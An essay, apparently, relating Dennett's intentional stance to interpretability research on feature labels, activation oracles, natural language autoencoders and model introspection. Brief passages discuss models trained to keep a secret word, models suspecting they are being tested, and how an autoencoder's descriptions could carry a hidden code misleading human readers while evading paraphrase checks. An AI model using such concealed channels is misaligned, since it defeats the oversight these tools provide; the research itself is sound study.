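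These dictionaries don't contradict each other, but the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even contradictory interpretations of a language can fit the evidence equally well. He imagined a translator among people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". But "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. If the translator adjusts the rest of the dictionary to match, either translation can pass every test. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that each complete dictionary works by itself, but a translator who switched between two of them would generally go wrong. Quine thought the translator couldn't settle which translation was right because there was nothing more to find out about what the speaker means.

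Donald Davidson, who accepted Quine's conclusion, thought it fairly harmless, like the fact that we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks it is more serious, because two equally good interpretations might make different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make 100 yes-or-no predictions each. They agree and are right 70 times, and agree and are wrong 10 times. They disagree about the other 20, and each is right on 10 of them, with no pattern that would help either to improve his theory. Each man is right 80 times and treats his errors as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs.

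A footnote in the same article describes a case closer to that of the coffee feature. Two people agree about everything a machine will do, but interpret it as running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which events are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running "has no answer". If "coffee" and "word beginning with *cof*" fit the network equally well in every respect, he would presumably say that the question of whether the feature misfires on "coffin" has no answer either.

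According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis tried to limit such ties by proposing that some properties are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit, words refer to the most natural candidates. For example, rabbits are more natural than undetached rabbit parts. The proposal would also exclude a label like "coffee until 2040 and tea afterwards". It helps less in choosing between the drink and the spelling, since both seem to be ordinary things for a feature to track.

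*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that Dennett didn't need Quine and only made extra enemies by siding with him. But if Dennett no longer accepted that rival interpretations can tie, he would need something to break the ties. Whatever broke them, such as history or naturalness, would then fix the meaning in those cases, and the stance would only be a way of discovering it.

Dennett accepts that interpretations can tie, but this doesn't commit him to saying that they are all equally good. We can refute an interpretation by showing that its defenders have to invent ever stranger beliefs to save it. He also points out that no one has grown rich by betting on astrology's predictions, although people have grown rich by selling them.

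### One feature or the whole system?

So far the stance has mostly been used to interpret whole systems (chess computers, Ella, a tribe), but interpretability researchers want to know about single features. In "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", the third chapter of *Brainstorms*, Dennett is sceptical about the similar hope that scientists might one day read a person's beliefs off the brain.

Dennett imagines Sam, a respected art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may think they are good because love has blinded him, or he may know they are bad and be acting out of loyalty. He would say and do the same things in either case. Dennett suspects that it is incoherent to insist that something in Sam's brain must settle which explanation is true, though he admits that he can't prove it.

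In one of his arguments (p. 44), a scientist tries to write a belief into a brain by rewiring Tom, an only child, to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether Tom has any brothers or sisters, Tom mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. If Tom is baffled by his own answer, or insists that he is an only child with an older brother, he hasn't acquired the belief. To give it to him, the scientist would have to add many other beliefs that fit with it.

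Chalmers describes a similar experiment on a language model. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one layer of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change spread to some related answers. But when it had to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The model did better than Tom, but the edit still fell well short of giving it a belief. Later methods may spread such changes further. It would then be more reasonable to say the model has the belief, because the rest of its behaviour would fit it.

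Dennett also argues that a brain can't store all of a person's knowledge as sentences (pp. 45–46). Most people know that New York is not on the moon, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and endlessly many other such facts. The brain must therefore work out most of them when they are needed. If the mechanism for doing this also relied on stored sentences, it would lead to a regress like Ryle's, so some information has to be in how the system is organised. This means that even a perfect dictionary of a neural network's features would leave out some of the information in the network, because part of it is in what the weights do with the features.

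This view still allows inner parts to have content, since the coin detector's Q is itself an inner state. Dennett accepts that the brain uses codes for things like the tension of the eye muscles, although the person has no beliefs about that (p. 43). He says one would interpret such codes by working out what each representation contributes to the behaviour of the whole system (p. 50). Where two readings make no difference to behaviour, the content is indeterminate.

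On Dennett's view, then, a feature can have a meaning only as part of an interpretation of the system it belongs to. That meaning will usually be less than a belief. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even a complete thought might be a goal, a prediction or a supposition, depending on what the system does with it.

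*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that the structures linguists describe can be real patterns in a neural network even if no fixed circuit corresponds to them. It supports research into the network's mechanisms but expresses doubt that this will clearly show which algorithms are the real ones.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) describes a mathematical version of the stance that does assign meanings to inner states. An interpretation map pairs each state of a system with a set of probabilities about the world, and the probabilities have to change as they should when the system receives new evidence. Suppose we interpret state 1 of some device as "the chance of rain is 20%", and suppose that the sky is cloudy before 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. If the device then detects clouds, the chance of rain should become

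$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 43\%.$$

So the device's next state has to mean "the chance of rain is 43%". If we have already interpreted that state as "10%", at least one of our labels is wrong. An interpreter who gives one state a meaning is committed to meanings for others, and can discover that they are inconsistent.

This makes it much harder to label states however one likes, but more than one labelling may still fit. If umbrellas sold out on exactly the days it rained, we could replace "rain" with "umbrellas will sell out" in every label, and all the sums would still be correct. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

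## Language models as readers of features

Dennett's account requires only a possible interpreter, but interpretability research needs actual ones, and there are too many features for people to read. Someone who spent a minute on each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's large dictionary would need nearly 65 years without a break, so language models now write most of the labels. This replaces the human interpreter with another interpreter, since a model that labels a feature "coffee" can already talk about coffee as well as a person can.

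### Writing a label and scoring it

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record a feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and it writes a label. GPT-3.5 then gets the label and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and predicts the number for each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

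The invented coffee feature has the values 1.5, 0, 0 and 0.6 on "coffee", "tea", "copy" and "coffin". Here is how three labels would score:

| Label | Predictions for the four words | Score without "coffin" | Score with "coffin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| words beginning with *cof* | 10, 0, 0, 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| coffee and, more weakly, coffins | 10, 0, 0, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

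If the test leaves out "coffin", all three labels score perfectly. If it includes "coffin", the label that lists everything the feature responds to scores highest, and under that label none of its responses are errors. The score therefore helps us find out what a feature responds to, but not which responses are errors.

This way of labelling and scoring began at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to predict their activations. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones, though more capable models did better than less capable ones.

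*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the labels that GPT-4 itself had scored highest, the top 0.6%. When one of these labels implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The audit also intervened on the neurons to test each label as a claim about what the neuron does, and found that even the most confident labels had little or no causal efficacy. This is presumably in part because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

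Researchers have since moved on to the features of sparse autoencoders, and they choose the examples more carefully. A model that saw only the strongest activations of the coffee feature would see "coffee" and never "coffin". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that avoids this by sorting documents into groups by how strongly they activate the feature, including a group that doesn't activate it at all, and showing the labelling model some of each. The model then uses its label, of at most 20 words, to predict which group each of 50 documents came from.

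In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies each write feature labels and test the other's, so a label can't succeed just because the same model wrote and interpreted it. The test includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one, which makes overly broad labels less likely to score well.

### A rule that never reads the label

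A good score still may not be evidence for the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. In each test, a language model read a label and some short texts with certain tokens marked, then judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label. The software had cut most of the texts that activated the feature so that the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The rule was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

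The website hadn't kept the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. With the marks on inactive examples placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0%, still higher than the models'. The models rarely followed the rule in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer, so its high accuracy doesn't mean that they were using it. But nobody could tell from the models' score alone that they had used the labels.

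Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's data. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that predicted activity on the first five texts in each file reached 0.227, because OpenAI had listed the texts with the strongest activations first.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and the advantage disappears when the model is given a different feature's label. One commercial model passed this test on ordinary text cut at random places. Its predictions correlated with the activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. So labels can contain information about features, though a correlation of 0.331 is far from perfect.

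### Coffee, Morocco and exposure

Ronge and colleagues, who found the coffee feature that is active on "coffin", checked labels more directly. They used one SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. They wrote texts that should or should not activate a feature if its label was right, then turned the feature up or down to see whether the model's output changed accordingly.

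Some labels matched how their features behaved. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the favourite drink given in the model's output changed from a margarita to coffee.

Other labels did badly. A feature labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". A supposed climate-change feature was active on about 97% of all tokens.

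Labels were also poor at telling features apart. More than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee, and three with the same label, "references to coffee", behaved differently. For five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues listed ten words to fit each label. The matching feature was the one that responded most on only two of the five lists.

These cases were chosen as illustrations, so we can't estimate from them how often labels fail. A feature with a bad label may still have a meaning. The feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the photographic kind of exposure, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras. The label "the word *exposure*" would have predicted both results. The labelling model seems to have missed this simple pattern.

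### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, instead of labelling features one by one. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of questions and called them activation oracles.

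An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add an activation vector from the model being read, scaled to match the size of the activation already there. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the other model had received, in some it had to classify a text with a yes or no, and in some it had to give the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations.

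To check the oracle's answers, Karvonen and colleagues used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. That rate is low, but the oracle can't have copied the word from the text, because it never appeared there.

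Most questions lack this safeguard. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle given activations from a film review may reconstruct the review and answer as any reader of it would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the answering model did just as well with only the original text and no activations. A capable reader can supply the answer itself, just as the unrestricted alignment maps supplied the algorithm they found in random networks.

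*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety questions in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to be right or wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### From activations to words and back

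An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. Like a sparse autoencoder, their system compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation $h$ into a description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

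$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can help researchers explain and change a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected that the training data included English prompts with untranslated foreign answers, and then found such examples. In another test, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the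 reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house".

Descriptions of something nobody can observe, such as whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven sets of test questions to look more like ordinary requests, and the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or equally often. This supports using the descriptions as a rough guide, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

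The verbalizer also makes things up, such as a historical source that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the words to relate to the activation's content. They rely on the first stage of training to establish that relation. Before the two models begin rebuilding activations, they learn from summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text.

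*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which those initial guesses were deliberately false. After training, the system's FVE was 0.68, nearly matching the 0.70 of a normally trained system, but a judge rated 99.3% of its claims about the text implausible. Even in the normally trained system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model. The share of plausible claims was much higher in Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, at 64% for claims about a text's theme but only 24% for claims about details.

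One possible explanation is that both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. Another is that the false claims followed a pattern. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever the text was about Latin American textiles. The reconstructor could learn to produce the activation for Latin American textiles from that phrase. The phrase would then serve as a sign for Latin American textiles between the two models, but it would mislead human readers.

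Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which hardly affected the reconstruction. That is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But the test would miss a code carried by the subject of a false claim, because a false claim about fishing villages is still about fishing villages in French. To detect one, we need to compare the descriptions with something other than the activations they help to rebuild.

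### Does the labelling model bring back the homunculus?

Dennett's strategy requires each reader to be less clever than the one it replaces. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it reads, so it is about equally clever, and a reader that is very different from the model may do worse. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. In their tests, a reader's similarity to that model mattered more than its capability. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels. A version with 70 billion weights scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. The copy's advantage was larger on whole activations, which none of the models had been trained to describe. It scored 50, while the larger model scored 34 even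 with the map.

The labelling model isn't part of Llama, and it isn't meant to explain how Llama understands coffee. If it were, this would be the original regress, with one Llama inside another. Llama could write about coffee before anyone labelled its features, and it still does so by multiplication and addition. The labelling model replaces a person who was also outside the network, so the change doesn't remove an interpreter from inside it.

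One can reply that the labelling model is a measuring instrument. A digital thermometer is far more complicated than a cup of tea, and somebody has to read its display, but the tea would be just as hot without it. Likewise, a feature could have its meaning even if no model existed that could describe it.

This reply works only if the reading depends on the thing being measured. A thermometer that showed 60 degrees for both tea and ice would not be measuring temperature. The model that labelled the "papers" feature of an untrained network came close to being such a thermometer, since most of what it wrote came from its own knowledge. At a minimum, the right label has to predict the feature's activity on new texts better than a wrong label does, including on weak activations and on words like "coffin" that separate rival labels. It also has to predict what happens when someone turns the feature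 up or down, as "the word *exposure*" did for the passage about cameras.

A label that passes these tests describes something real in the network, but the label "coffee and, more weakly, coffins" could pass them too. If "coffee" is the feature's meaning, and not just a rough summary of its activity, the label should also predict which activations are mistakes. On the view that training history fixes content, researchers could test this by switching the feature off wherever "coffin" appears in a large sample of the training texts. The network's predictions should get better overall if the feature means "coffee", because the activity on "coffin" was harming them, and worse if it means "word beginning with *cof*". None of the scoring methods above includes such a test.

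### When a model reads its own states

A thermometer is separate from the tea it measures. The comparison fits less well if a model can read its own activations, because the reader is then part of the network it is reading.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can notice and name concepts injected into their activations. He made a vector for a concept such as "bread" by taking a model's activations on a prompt involving the concept and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. These models date from 2025, and the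 more capable models in the study generally did better, so newer models may succeed more often.

Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends on the state it describes, wasn't worked out from the model's earlier output, and comes from a representation of the state rather than just a push to say a certain word. A model pushed towards saying "love" may well answer "love" when asked what it is thinking about, without having detected anything. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected a thought at all, because a push towards the word "bread" doesn't by itself make "yes" a more likely answer. He regards this as indirect evidence of such a representation and did not identify the representation itself.

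Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that noticing an injected thought and knowing what it is about are separate abilities. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models from the Qwen and Llama families. At the best layer for each task, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of trials but named the right concept in only 14%. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model reported one.

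About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If it had a vague idea of the content, its wrong guesses would more likely be near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected the injection almost as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. This suggests that many of the correct names came from the injection continuing to push the model towards the word during its answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

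Even a report of "something unusual" may not mean "something altered inside me". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported these as injections, although they were instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size. The rule would often be right, but nothing in it would represent the activation as altered. It would fit Dennett's account of a simple homunculus, since a single switch could do its job.

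Later experiments suggest that some models have more access to content than Lederman and Mahowald's did. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, which handles images as well as text, noticed and named the injected concept in 34.7% of trials. It was also the only one of the comparable models in the study to name the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when only being pushed towards the word. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three smaller models had to say where in a prompt a concept had been injected, using concepts and settings chosen because the models could do this well. Writing the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it did not produce the same answers, so the models weren't just looking for an odd word.

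A model can also name an injected concept without noticing the injection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluators began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought about a certain word, and let the model supply the word. A model called Nemotron named 93 of 99 concepts correctly. Since the evaluators had already written that it detected a thought, this result doesn't show that it would have noticed the injection by itself.

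None of these experiments could show that a state gets its meaning from the model's reading of it. Lindsey counted "bread" as the correct answer because he had made the vector from a prompt about bread, so the vector's content was settled, at least for the purposes of the experiment, before the model reported anything. If the report gave the state its meaning, something else would have to give the report's own activations theirs, and the regress would continue inside the model. Ordinary uses of activations don't raise this difficulty. As Singh and colleagues note, a model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is introspecting on them.
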